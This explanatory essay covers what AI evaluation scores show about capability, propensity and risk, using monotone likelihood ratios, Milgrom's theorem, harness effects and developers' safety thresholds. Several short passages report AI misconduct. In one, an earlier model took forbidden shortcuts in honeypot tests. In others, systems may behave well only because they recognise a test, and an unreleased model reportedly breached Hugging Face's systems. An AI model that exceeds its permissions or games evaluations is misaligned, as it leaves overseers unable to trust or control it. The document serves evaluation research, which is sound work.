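# When Higher Evaluation Scores Justify Higher Estimates of AI Capability and Risk

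## What an evaluation score is evidence about

An AI evaluation is a test that researchers run on an AI system to learn something about it that they cannot observe directly. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks known as items. A program or a person grades the system's answers to produce a score, often the percentage correct. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. The largest developers also use scores to decide how tightly to secure a model and whether to release it.

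A percentage on a set of hacking puzzles matters mainly as evidence about hacking outside the test. The unobserved quantity is a hidden parameter, θ, and the score is a signal, s, whose probability depends on θ. If the test meets certain conditions, it can be proved that a higher s supports a higher estimate of θ. Under other conditions this is false, though most readers of benchmark tables take it for granted. Whether it holds depends partly on what θ represents.

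### Capability, propensity and risk

A score on a hacking test might inform an estimate of a system's capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do when it has several options), or its risk (how much harm to expect from it). Risk depends on capability, propensity, and much else, such as who has access to the system, what they want from it, and which safeguards are in place.

OpenAI assessed capability, propensity and risk separately for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released on 3 September 2026. As evidence of capability, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which requires the model to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and expert-led trials in which Astra broke out of a hardened web browser. The evidence on propensity comes partly from honeypots, tests that put a forbidden shortcut within the model's reach. Without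 the safeguards of the public product, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to take the shortcut in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. On risk, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. It would be a serious mistake to read the 100% score as a measure of danger, because measured capability rose from Sol to Astra while one measure of bad propensity fell, and OpenAI's conclusion about risk depended on safeguards that neither kind of test measures.

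In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes similar distinctions. It argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

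Tests also give stronger evidence about some of these quantities than about others. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a success sets a lower bound on capability, but a failure sets no upper bound, because better tools or further training might later lead to success. They also argue that a honeypot test can catch a system misbehaving, but that good behaviour is weak evidence of good propensities, because the system may have recognised the test. On this view, Sol's 56% is a firmer finding than Astra's zero. The zero is still some evidence, and how much it should count depends on how likely a badly disposed model would have been to score zero too.

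### Scoring as inference

Suppose the interest is in capability alone. Getting from s to θ still takes a theory of how capability produces answers, and most people who report scores never state theirs. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, trace the usual unstated theory to psychometrics, the statistics of human testing. In classical test theory the observed score is the true score plus random error:

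s = θ + ε

The error ε averages zero and has no correlation with θ. If that is right, a longer test brings the average score ever closer to the truth. Jo and Wilson think it is wrong for language models, which respond to features of a test that ought not to matter. Their fuller account of the score on an item is

s = θ + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + ε

Settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Context includes the system prompt, the standing instructions given before the question. These extra effects may not average out over a long test. The items in a benchmark tend to share a style because the same people wrote them. A model with a true accuracy of 70% that does five points better in that style produces the same data as a model with a true accuracy of 75% and no such advantage, and adding more items in the same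 style can't distinguish the two. Jo and Wilson prove a general version of this and recommend asking each question in many random rewordings, so that the effects of phrasing may cancel out.

Jo and Wilson then checked whether the problem arises in practice. They gave seven small open-source models eight tasks from two existing benchmarks and compared each model's score on the original wording of a task with its average score over rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations they found a systematic difference, of up to 15 percentage points. The original wording raised some models' scores and lowered others', with no visible pattern, so an analyst cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant from every score, and rankings can change. The score of a stronger model, gpt-4.1-mini, still differed by up to 8 points. All of these models are old, and wording may well matter less to current ones. But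 the argument about identical data doesn't depend on the size of the effect, and Jo and Wilson add that even a perfectly stable score might measure the wrong thing.

### One model, two harnesses

For systems that act over many steps, the effect of context can be much larger than 15 points. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and its score compares how many actions the system needs with how many people need. The model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the game's state, sends back its moves and manages its memory. On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

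The lower figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long. The two headline runs also differed in reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts, but this doesn't explain the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

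OpenAI had already seen something similar with Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The effect also occurs outside games. Barnett and Thiergart cite a much older case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a first evaluation and 71% after another team built better tooling around it.

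A score therefore describes a model under particular test conditions, and neither of Astra's two scores is more real than the other. ARC Prize reports both because one compares models on equal terms and the other measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The second is more relevant to someone worried about what a determined user could get out of Astra. Elicitation is the general name for the prompts, tools, computing power and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a system can do. Every estimate of capability depends on some level of elicitation, whether stated or not.

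Comparing scores obtained under different conditions can exaggerate the difference between models. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many outlets, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which still puts it far ahead of Sol, but by a factor of about eight instead of nearly thirteen.

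### From a score to a probability

This example uses one hidden quantity and one set of test conditions, both as simple as possible. A system either can or cannot do some dangerous task, and the test returns a low, medium or high score. The first two rows below give the probability of each score for each kind of system.

| | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable system | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
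| Capable system | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood ratio (capable ÷ incapable) | 1/6 | 1 | 6 |
| Probability of capability after the score, from 20% before | 4% | 20% | 60% |

The probability that an analyst gives to capability before seeing the score is the prior. Here it is 20%, which might reflect how earlier models of about the same size turned out. The probability after seeing the score is the posterior. What takes the analyst from one to the other is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed score if the system is capable divided by its probability if it is not. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds:

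posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A high score multiplies these by 6, which gives 6 to 4, or 60%. A low score divides them by 6, which gives 1 to 24, or 4%. A middling score is equally likely from either kind of system and changes nothing. Counting heads gives the same answer. Among 100 systems, 20 are capable and 12 of those score high, while 80 are incapable and 8 of those score high, so 12 of the 20 high scorers are capable. (It is a coincidence that this 60% matches the 0.6 in the table. From a prior of 50%, a high score would lead to about 86%.)

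The posteriors rise with the score, as one would expect, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this. It only compares the two entries in a column and doesn't use the order of the scores. If we swap the last two entries in each row, incapable systems score low, middling or high with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and capable ones with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A middling score then raises the estimate to 60%, while a high score leaves it at 20%.

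A test could be like that if incapable systems scored very high when their training data included the answers and very low when it didn't, while capable systems lost marks on items with faulty answer keys and mostly scored in the middle. OpenAI worried that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might reflect answers in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol.

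The idea that a higher score means a higher estimate is therefore an assumption about the first two rows of the table, known formally as the monotone likelihood ratio condition. The rows also depend on which hidden quantity we are estimating. If well-behaved and badly behaved systems are equally likely to score high on a hacking test, the likelihood ratio for propensity is 1, so a high score is no evidence about propensity, even if it is strong evidence about capability.

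### What developers and governments do with scores

The assumption matters because developers base decisions on it. Their safety frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

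In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Neither condition is defined by a score, so evaluators have to infer from benchmarks and expert trials whether a model meets it. OpenAI took several weeks to do this for Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Two days later it released the model with added protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

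"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker finding than "meets the threshold", and the table shows how much weaker. A developer that takes precautions whenever the probability of capability exceeds 10% will act on both a high score and a middling one, even though the middling score leaves the probability at its prior of 20%. A developer that waits for 50% will act only on the high score. If the posterior probability rises with the score, either policy amounts to taking precautions at or above a certain score. Otherwise, a score cutoff will restrict some systems whose probability of capability is below the developer's threshold and miss some whose probability is above it.

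OpenAI has since changed parts of this framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it after another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was still using the rating scale in November, when it rated a specialised hacking model Critical and limited it to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass at each stage from research to public release, with tests of both the model and its safeguards.

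In the summer of 2026, Anthropic revised the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. In early November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it may soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article that relays a TechCrunch report. The company had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, but it conceded that it had not always noticed such accelerations promptly.

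In these episodes, governments act mainly as testers. In August, for example, OpenAI committed to having relevant agencies examine Astra's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart see a wider policy use for evaluation results, as shared reference points in debates over regulation and the pace of development.

A recent proposal would tie limits to a score more directly than any of these frameworks do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other measurements. So far, models with lower perplexity have been more capable. On OpenAI's internal test data,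 log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. But Pachocki points out that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Two systems with the same perplexity can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do, and a limit based on perplexity alone would treat them alike.

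## When a higher score always supports a higher estimate

So far we have treated systems as either capable or incapable. Capability usually comes in degrees, so an analyst's estimate is a set of probabilities over many levels of θ, and it is less obvious what makes one estimate higher than another. The economist Paul Milgrom settled this for signals of every kind in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981). He wanted to model markets in which good news about a firm raises its share price, but economists had no formal account of what makes news good. The account he developed applies to test scores without changes.

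### The two definitions

Let f(x | θ) be the probability that a system at level θ gets the score x. A test has a monotone likelihood ratio (MLR) if, for every pair of scores x > y and every pair of levels H > L,

f(x | H) / f(x | L) ≥ f(y | H) / f(y | L)

In other words, the higher score favours the higher level at least as strongly as the lower score does. If the left side is always greater than the right, the MLR is strict. Here is a test with three levels of capability and a strict MLR:

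| | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Moderate system | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Strong system | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Moderate ÷ weak | 0.5 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Strong ÷ moderate | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2 |

Both ratios rise from left to right. The ratio of strong to weak is their product, so it rises too. In general, checking neighbouring levels is enough.

First-order stochastic dominance compares two whole distributions. Distribution A dominates distribution B if, for every threshold t, A gives at least as much probability to values above t as B does. The dominance is strict if A gives more for at least one t. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, lists two equivalent definitions. The first is that the average of every non-decreasing function is at least as high under A as under B. The second is that we can produce A by drawing values from B and adding non-negative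 amounts.

Even if the scores of strong systems dominate the scores of weak systems, the posterior for θ after a high score may not dominate the posterior after a low score. These two kinds of dominance are easy to confuse, and the difference matters because an evaluator usually has data on scores but wants to draw conclusions about posteriors.

### Milgrom's theorem

Milgrom calls a score x "more favorable" than a score y if the posterior after x strictly dominates the posterior after y for every non-degenerate prior, meaning every prior that doesn't put all its probability on a single level. He proves that x is more favourable than y if and only if, for every pair of levels H > L,

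f(x | H) / f(x | L) > f(y | H) / f(y | L)

So every higher score is more favourable than every lower one exactly when the test has a strict MLR. Liang (2022) notes in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that the same proof, with weak inequalities throughout, connects the ordinary MLR with ordinary dominance.

Suppose an analyst's prior for the three-level test is 50% weak, 30% moderate and 20% strong. Bayes' rule gives these posteriors:

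| | Prior | After low | After middling | After high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 73% | 45% | 19% |
| Moderate | 30% | 22% | 36% | 35% |
| Strong | 20% | 5% | 18% | 46% |
| At least moderate | 50% | 27% | 55% | 81% |

The probability that the system is at least moderate rises with the score, and so does the probability that it is strong. But the probability that it is exactly moderate falls from 36% to 35% between a middling score and a high one, because the moderate level loses more probability to the strong level than it gains from below. So the probability that a model is High but short of Critical, in OpenAI's terms, need not keep rising with the score. The theorem also compares scores only with each other, not with the prior. A middling score makes a strong system more probable than a low score does, but still leaves that probability slightly below its prior of 20%.

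### Why the theorem holds

To prove that the ratio condition is necessary, suppose x is more favourable than y. The definition covers every non-degenerate prior, including that of an analyst who gives levels L and H a probability of one half each. Her prior odds are 1, so her posterior odds of H are f(x | H) / f(x | L) after x and f(y | H) / f(y | L) after y. With only two possible levels, one posterior strictly dominates another only if it gives H more probability, so the ratio for x must be greater. Since L and H could be any two levels, the condition must hold for every pair.

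To prove that the condition is sufficient, start from any prior g and choose a cut c that leaves some prior probability on each side. For every level H above the cut and every level L at or below it, cross-multiplying the ratio condition gives

f(x | H) f(y | L) > f(y | H) f(x | L)

Multiply both sides by g(H) and add up over all the levels above the cut. Then multiply by g(L) and add up over all the levels at or below it. (If θ varies continuously, these sums are integrals.) Write A(x) for the sum of g(H) f(x | H) above the cut and B(x) for the sum of g(L) f(x | L) at or below it. The result is

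A(x) B(y) > A(y) B(x), so A(x) / B(x) > A(y) / B(y)

By Bayes' rule, A(x) / B(x) is the posterior odds that θ lies above the cut after the analyst sees x. These odds are higher after x than after y for every cut, so the posterior after x dominates the posterior after y.

Suppose the cut in the three-level example is between weak and moderate. For a high score, A is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.21 and B is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the odds of being above the cut are 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. For a middling score, A is 0.18 and B is 0.15, so the odds are 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55%.

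A shorter proof shows more clearly where the probability moves. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) uses it for scores that equal θ plus a well-behaved error, but the main step needs only MLR. At each level, the posterior after x divided by the posterior after y equals a constant times f(x | θ) / f(y | θ), which rises with θ. For a high score against a middling one, the posterior ratio is 0.42 at weak, 0.95 at moderate and 2.54 at strong. Because the ratio rises and crosses 1 only once, levels below the crossing lose probability and levels above it gain, so every quantile of the posterior stays the same or goes up. This helps a cautious developer who plans for the 95th percentile of capability and pays little attention to the average.

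Several standard statistical models have a strict MLR, and Milgrom's list includes Poisson counts and normal distributions that differ in their mean. Suppose that the number of software flaws a system finds in a fixed time follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of two for a moderate system and four for a strong one. Then each extra flaw doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the system being strong, however many it has already found.

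### Transcripts and score ranges

Much of the evidence from an evaluation isn't a number. An expert trial produces a transcript, and a hacking exercise produces a record of which steps the system completed. Milgrom's third proposition covers such results. He calls two results equivalent if they lead to the same posterior from every prior, and comparable if they are equivalent or one is more favourable than the other. If all possible results of a test are comparable with one another, a single number can replace each result without losing any information about θ, and that number has a strict MLR. One such number is the posterior average of any bounded increasing function of θ, calculated from any non-degenerate prior.

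If there are only two levels of θ, all results are comparable, because there is only one likelihood ratio to rank them by. With three levels this can fail. For example, a system might solve the hardest task but fail some easy ones in one transcript, and solve everything except the hardest task in another. Suppose the first, erratic transcript has probability 0.02 from a weak system, 0.02 from a moderate one and 0.08 from a strong one, while the second, steady transcript has probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.10. The steady transcript is much better evidence that a system is moderate and not weak (a likelihood ratio of 5, compared with 1 for the erratic transcript). The erratic transcript is much better evidence that it is strong and not moderate (a ratio of 4, compared with 1 for the steady transcript). No ranking of the two transcripts is right for every analyst, so a grader who reduces each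 of them to one number is choosing which of these comparisons the ranking will reflect.

Reports may also give a range instead of an exact score. Milgrom's fourth proposition is that, under a strict MLR, learning that a score lies between a and b is more favourable than learning that it lies between c and d, as long as a ≥ c, b ≥ d and the ranges are not identical. This holds even if the ranges overlap, as 50–80 and 30–60 do from 50 to 60. A score in 60–80 is more favourable than one in 50–60, which is more favourable than one in 30–50. The posterior for a range is a weighted average of the posteriors for its parts, so 50–80 is more favourable than 30–60.

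The proposition does not apply when one range contains the other, as 30–70 contains 40–60. It also assumes the ranges were fixed before anyone saw the score. If a developer picks the range after seeing the score, that choice is itself evidence.

### Higher averages, dominance and MLR

Someone who defends a benchmark might claim that capable systems score higher on average, that the scores of capable systems dominate those of incapable ones, or that the test has an MLR. People often treat these claims as interchangeable. In fact MLR implies dominance, and dominance implies an average at least as high, but neither implication runs the other way. The next test, with two kinds of system and a prior of 20%, has dominance without MLR:

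| | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable system | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Capable system | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Probability of capability after the score | 14% | 8% | 56% |

This could happen if capable systems tended either to complete a simulated attack or to refuse at the first step, while incapable ones sometimes got halfway. If, for example, 60% of capable systems and 40% of incapable ones score at least middling, and 50% of capable systems and 10% of incapable ones score high, then capable systems are more likely to reach each threshold. But an analyst should still lower her estimate of the probability that a system is capable from 14% to 8% if its score is middling instead of low.

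Holmstrom gives a more extreme example. One kind of system scores 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the other scores 1 or 3. The second kind's scores dominate the first's, yet a system that scores 2 must be of the first kind, and one that scores 1 must be of the second.

A higher outcome can support a lower estimate of the hidden quantity, even if more of that quantity always raises the outcome. In an example of Milgrom's, a worker's effort lies between 0 and 0.9, and profit equals effort plus luck, which is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Extra effort always adds to profit. But a profit of 0.9 can come only from the greatest possible effort without luck, and a profit of 1.0 only from luck with no effort. An employer who pays more for higher profits would therefore pay more to the worker who made no effort than to the one who made the most.

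*Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2020) gives an equivalent form of the likelihood-ratio condition that shows exactly how MLR differs from dominance. For two kinds of system, MLR holds exactly when the scores of the capable kind still dominate after we restrict attention to any set of scores. If we leave out the high scores in the table above, 80% of the remaining capable systems score low and 20% middling, compared with 67% and 33% of the remaining incapable systems. So among systems that miss the top score, incapable ones do better, even though capable ones dominate over the full range. An evaluator with data on systems of known capability could check for this by seeing whether the more capable ones still do better among those that missed the top score.

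A test that fails the MLR can still be useful. Milgrom's condition applies to one pair of scores at a time, and a high score is more favourable than either of the others for every prior. Only low and middling are in the wrong order. An analyst who knows the table can reorder the scores as middling, low, high, which restores the MLR and loses no information. People who see only the published score could be misled if they assume that a middling score is more favourable than a low one.

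### What dominance is still good for

Suppose a report reveals only that a system scored at or above a given mark. Capable systems are at least as likely as incapable ones to reach that mark, by the definition of dominance. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 1, so the report cannot lower the probability that the system is capable. In the 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 example, learning that a system scored at least middling gives a ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and raises the estimate from 20% to 27%. Learning that it scored exactly middling lowers the estimate to 8%. The less detailed report leads to a higher estimate because it leaves open the possibility that the score was high.

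The same reasoning works with many levels of θ. If the scores at each level dominate the scores at every lower level, the chance of reaching any fixed mark never falls as θ rises. A pass/fail test at that mark therefore has an MLR. By the weak form of Milgrom's theorem, the posterior after a pass then dominates the posterior after a fail, whatever the prior. This is reassuring when a safety framework attaches a precaution to a single pass mark.

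Even if capable systems score higher on average, learning that a system reached a certain score can lower the probability that it is capable. Suppose incapable systems score low, medium or high with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and capable ones with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. If we count these scores as 0, 1 and 2, incapable systems average 1.0 and capable ones 1.3. But only 70% of capable systems score medium or higher, compared with 90% of incapable ones. If we initially thought a system had a 20% chance of being capable, learning that it scored at least medium would lower that to about 16%.

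Dominance also doesn't guarantee that raising the cutoff will raise the estimate. Suppose the probabilities of low, middling and high scores are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for incapable systems and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for capable ones. Dominance holds, but a score that is at least middling raises the estimate from 20% to 33%, while a high score raises it only to 25%. A developer who raises the cutoff to single out the most worrying systems would therefore select a group with a smaller share of capable systems.

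Liang retells a similar example by Lagziel and Lehrer, in which an editor selects papers using a referee's grades on a nine-point scale from C- to A+. The referee reports a paper's true quality with probability 0.8 and otherwise reports a grade exactly two steps too high or too low. If the editor accepts only papers with reports of A or better, their average quality is close to B+. If she lowers the bar to A-, she accepts more papers and their average quality rises to about A-. This is presumably because papers that deserve an A are rare, so many of the reports of A are for B+ papers that the referee overrated.

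Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, shows that such reversals do not require an odd prior. In his construction, θ lies between 0 and 1, and the score is θ plus an independent error. The chance of reaching a mark of 1 rises steadily from one third at θ = 0 to certainty at θ = 1, while the chance of reaching a mark of 2 is one third at every level. So a system that reaches the lower mark is probably better than average, but reaching the higher mark gives no evidence about θ, whatever the prior. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) cites a related 1973 finding by Dawid that when very large errors are common enough, an extreme score can leave the analyst back near her prior.

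### One prior or every prior

Milgrom's definition is strict because it covers every prior an analyst could have. With two levels of θ, this strictness makes no difference, because the score with the higher likelihood ratio gives the higher posterior whether the prior is 1% or 90%.

With three levels it makes a large difference. For example, a pass/fail test has no MLR if weak systems pass with probability 0.2, moderate systems with probability 0.7 and strong systems with probability 0.6, perhaps because some strong systems refuse a task they recognise as dangerous. The table compares what three analysts would conclude from this test after a fail and after a pass. The averages score weak as 0, moderate as 1 and strong as 2.

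| Prior (weak, moderate, strong) | At least moderate | Strong | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 47% → 87% | 27% → 40% | 0.73 → 1.27 |
| 5%, 47.5%, 47.5% | 89% → 98% | 51% → 45% | 1.40 → 1.44 |
| 2%, 49%, 49% | 96% → 99% | 55% → 46% | 1.50 → 1.45 |

For the analyst with equal probabilities, the posterior after a pass dominates the posterior after a fail, just as it would if the test had an MLR. The analyst who gives weak systems a 5% probability estimates a higher average level after a pass than after a fail, but a lower probability that the system is strong. For the last analyst, even the average is lower after a pass.

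The reason is that "not strong" covers both weak and moderate systems, and the prior determines the mix. Systems that are not strong pass 45% of the time when the two levels are equally common, which is less often than strong systems, but they pass nearly 70% of the time when almost all of them are moderate, which is more often. Every two-row table of capable and incapable systems depends on a prior of this kind, because each row averages over the levels it combines.

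This can matter in practice because priors change as models improve. A test may work well while the main uncertainty is whether a system is weak or moderate, then fail once nobody expects a new model to be weak. By August 2026, for instance, OpenAI needed to know whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and a test that had separated earlier models well could still have been misleading about that.

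The middle row also shows why a rising average is weaker than dominance. An average depends on the numbers we attach to the levels. If weak, moderate and strong systems would cause 0, 1 and 10 units of harm, the middle analyst's expected harm is about 5.5 after a fail and 5.1 after a pass, even though the average level rises. This can't happen under dominance, because the average of every non-decreasing function of θ moves in the same direction or stays the same. A rising average is enough if the decision depends only on the average on one agreed scale, but it is a poor guide when most of the harm comes from the top level.

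An evaluator who needs only the average to rise with the score still needs MLR if the average must rise for every prior. For the analyst who gives L and H one half each, a higher average means a higher probability of H, and the ratio condition follows as before. Milgrom makes the same point about second-order dominance, a weaker ranking that also takes account of aversion to risk. A condition weaker than MLR is enough only if the priors are restricted.

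Liang arranges the assumptions for a single prior in a chain from strongest to weakest. MLR comes first, dominance among posteriors is two steps down, and nonnegative covariance between score and θ comes last. A correlation between a benchmark and some other measure of capability, which is probably the easiest evidence to collect, therefore supports only the weakest assumption. If the score and θ are jointly normal, all these conditions coincide. This may partly explain why people so easily go from "correlated with capability" to "higher is always more capable".

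### Whether an evaluator needs the strong version

For a single decision, a developer can often rely on a weaker condition than MLR. If the only question is whether a model is above a particular threshold, and the people deciding agree on a prior, they just need the probability of being above that threshold to rise with the score. They can calculate this directly from A(x) / B(x) at that threshold. Other thresholds and priors don't affect the decision.

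A published score is different because its readers include regulators, customers, rival developers and sceptics, whose priors the developer doesn't know. If the test has a strict MLR, the developer can describe a higher score as evidence of greater capability and be right for every reader who isn't already certain of the answer. If the ratio condition fails for some pair of levels, that description would be backwards for a reader torn between those two levels. Such a reader can be realistic, since people who have followed a model closely are often torn between two neighbouring levels. A small violation between levels that nobody confuses would do much less harm.

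An evaluator who can't confirm that MLR holds could publish the score along with what is known about the score distributions of reference systems at each level. Readers could then apply their own priors instead of relying on the evaluator's, as they must when a report gives only a posterior probability.

Under MLR, readers agree on which of two scores supports a higher estimate, but they may disagree about whether a particular score should raise their estimates. In the three-level test, a middling score raises the estimate of a reader who thinks the system is either weak or moderate and lowers the estimate of one who thinks it is either moderate or strong. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* notes that with only two levels, no signal can move two people's probabilities in opposite directions.

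A higher score can still push two readers' estimates further apart. On the two-level test in the previous section, a high score takes readers with priors of 1% and 20% to about 6% and 60%, so the gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 54. Before the test, though, both should expect the gap to shrink. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* proves that each reader expects less disagreement on average after a test than before it, and less still after a more informative one. Here the reader with the 1% prior expects an average gap of about 14 points and the reader with the 20% prior expects about 18, because both think a low score is more likely than a high one, and a low score brings their estimates within 4 points of each other.

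## When a score raises the estimate above the prior, and by how much

MLR determines only the order of the likelihood ratios. Whether a score should raise an analyst's estimate above her prior, and by how much, depends on how large those ratios are.

### Good, neutral and bad news

Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it leaves every prior unchanged, which happens exactly when the signal is equally probable at every level of θ. A signal is good news if it becomes more probable as θ increases, and bad news if it becomes less probable. "Good" means only that the signal supports a higher θ. In Milgrom's example, θ is the reliability of a system, so a period without failures is good news. If θ were the failure rate, the same period would be bad news.

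When θ has only two levels, a score raises the estimate if its likelihood ratio is above 1, lowers it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if the ratio equals 1. Under MLR the ratio passes 1 only once, so every score above that point raises the estimate and every score below it lowers the estimate. Unless the test is useless, there must be scores on both sides, because the probabilities in each row of the table add up to 1, so capable systems can't be more likely than incapable ones to get every score.

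Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, averaging 40 for incapable systems and 60 for capable ones. The neutral score is 50, halfway between the averages. A system that scores 48 has done much better than a typical incapable system, but its likelihood ratio is 0.67, so the estimate should fall. At 55 the ratio is 2.7, and at 60 it is 7.4.

With three or more levels, a score can fit none of the three kinds of news. For example, the middling score in the previous section's three-level test had probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which rise and then fall. So asking for "the" neutral score makes sense only after naming the two hypotheses being compared.

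### Measuring the size of an update

A likelihood ratio multiplies any prior odds by the same factor, but the percentage points it adds depend on the prior, so odds are the better scale for comparing pieces of evidence. The logarithm of the ratio is better still, because the logarithms for independent pieces of evidence can be added. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) traces this measure to the statistician I. J. Good, who called it the weight of evidence. In base 2 its unit is the bit, and one bit in favour of a hypothesis doubles its odds. A ratio of 6 is about 2.6 bits.

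*Phantom Evidence* stresses the denominator of the ratio, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is false. If incapable systems in the first section's two-level test scored high 30% of the time instead of 10%, and capable systems did as well as before, a high score would raise a 20% prior to only 33% instead of 60%.

### Three harmful answers can be reassuring

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out whether it will misbehave. A common form gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much we can infer from such a count. Kaur works at APIsec, a security vendor, so the argument deserves checking, but the results used here follow from the binomial formula, and anyone can recompute them.

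The hidden parameter is now the rate at which the model gives harmful answers to prompts of this kind, and the score is the number of harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. Kaur compares an elevated rate of 1% with an acceptable rate of 0.5%. If the prompts are independent trials, the likelihood ratio for k harmful answers is

Λ(k) = (0.01 / 0.005)^k × (0.99 / 0.995)^(520 − k)

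Each harmful answer doubles the ratio, and each harmless one lowers it by about half a percent. Because the ratio rises with k, the count has a strict MLR. The table also gives results for a harm ten times rarer, and shows the posterior probability that the rate is elevated after each count, starting from a prior of 20%.

| Harmful answers | Ratio, 1% against 0.5% | Posterior | Ratio, 0.1% against 0.05% | Posterior |
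|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 2% | 0.77 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 4% | 1.54 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 7% | 3.09 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 13% | 6.18 | 61% |
| 4 | 1.19 | 23% | 12.4 | 76% |

For the more common harm, the estimate rises above the prior only if the model gives at least four harmful answers. A model with the elevated rate would give 5.2 on average and one with the acceptable rate 2.6, and the neutral point is 3.75. If these are the two hypotheses, three harmful answers should lower the estimate, even though someone who reads that a model helped with three harmful requests will probably think worse of it. The model could still have the elevated rate, since a model with that rate gives three or fewer harmful answers about 24% of the time.

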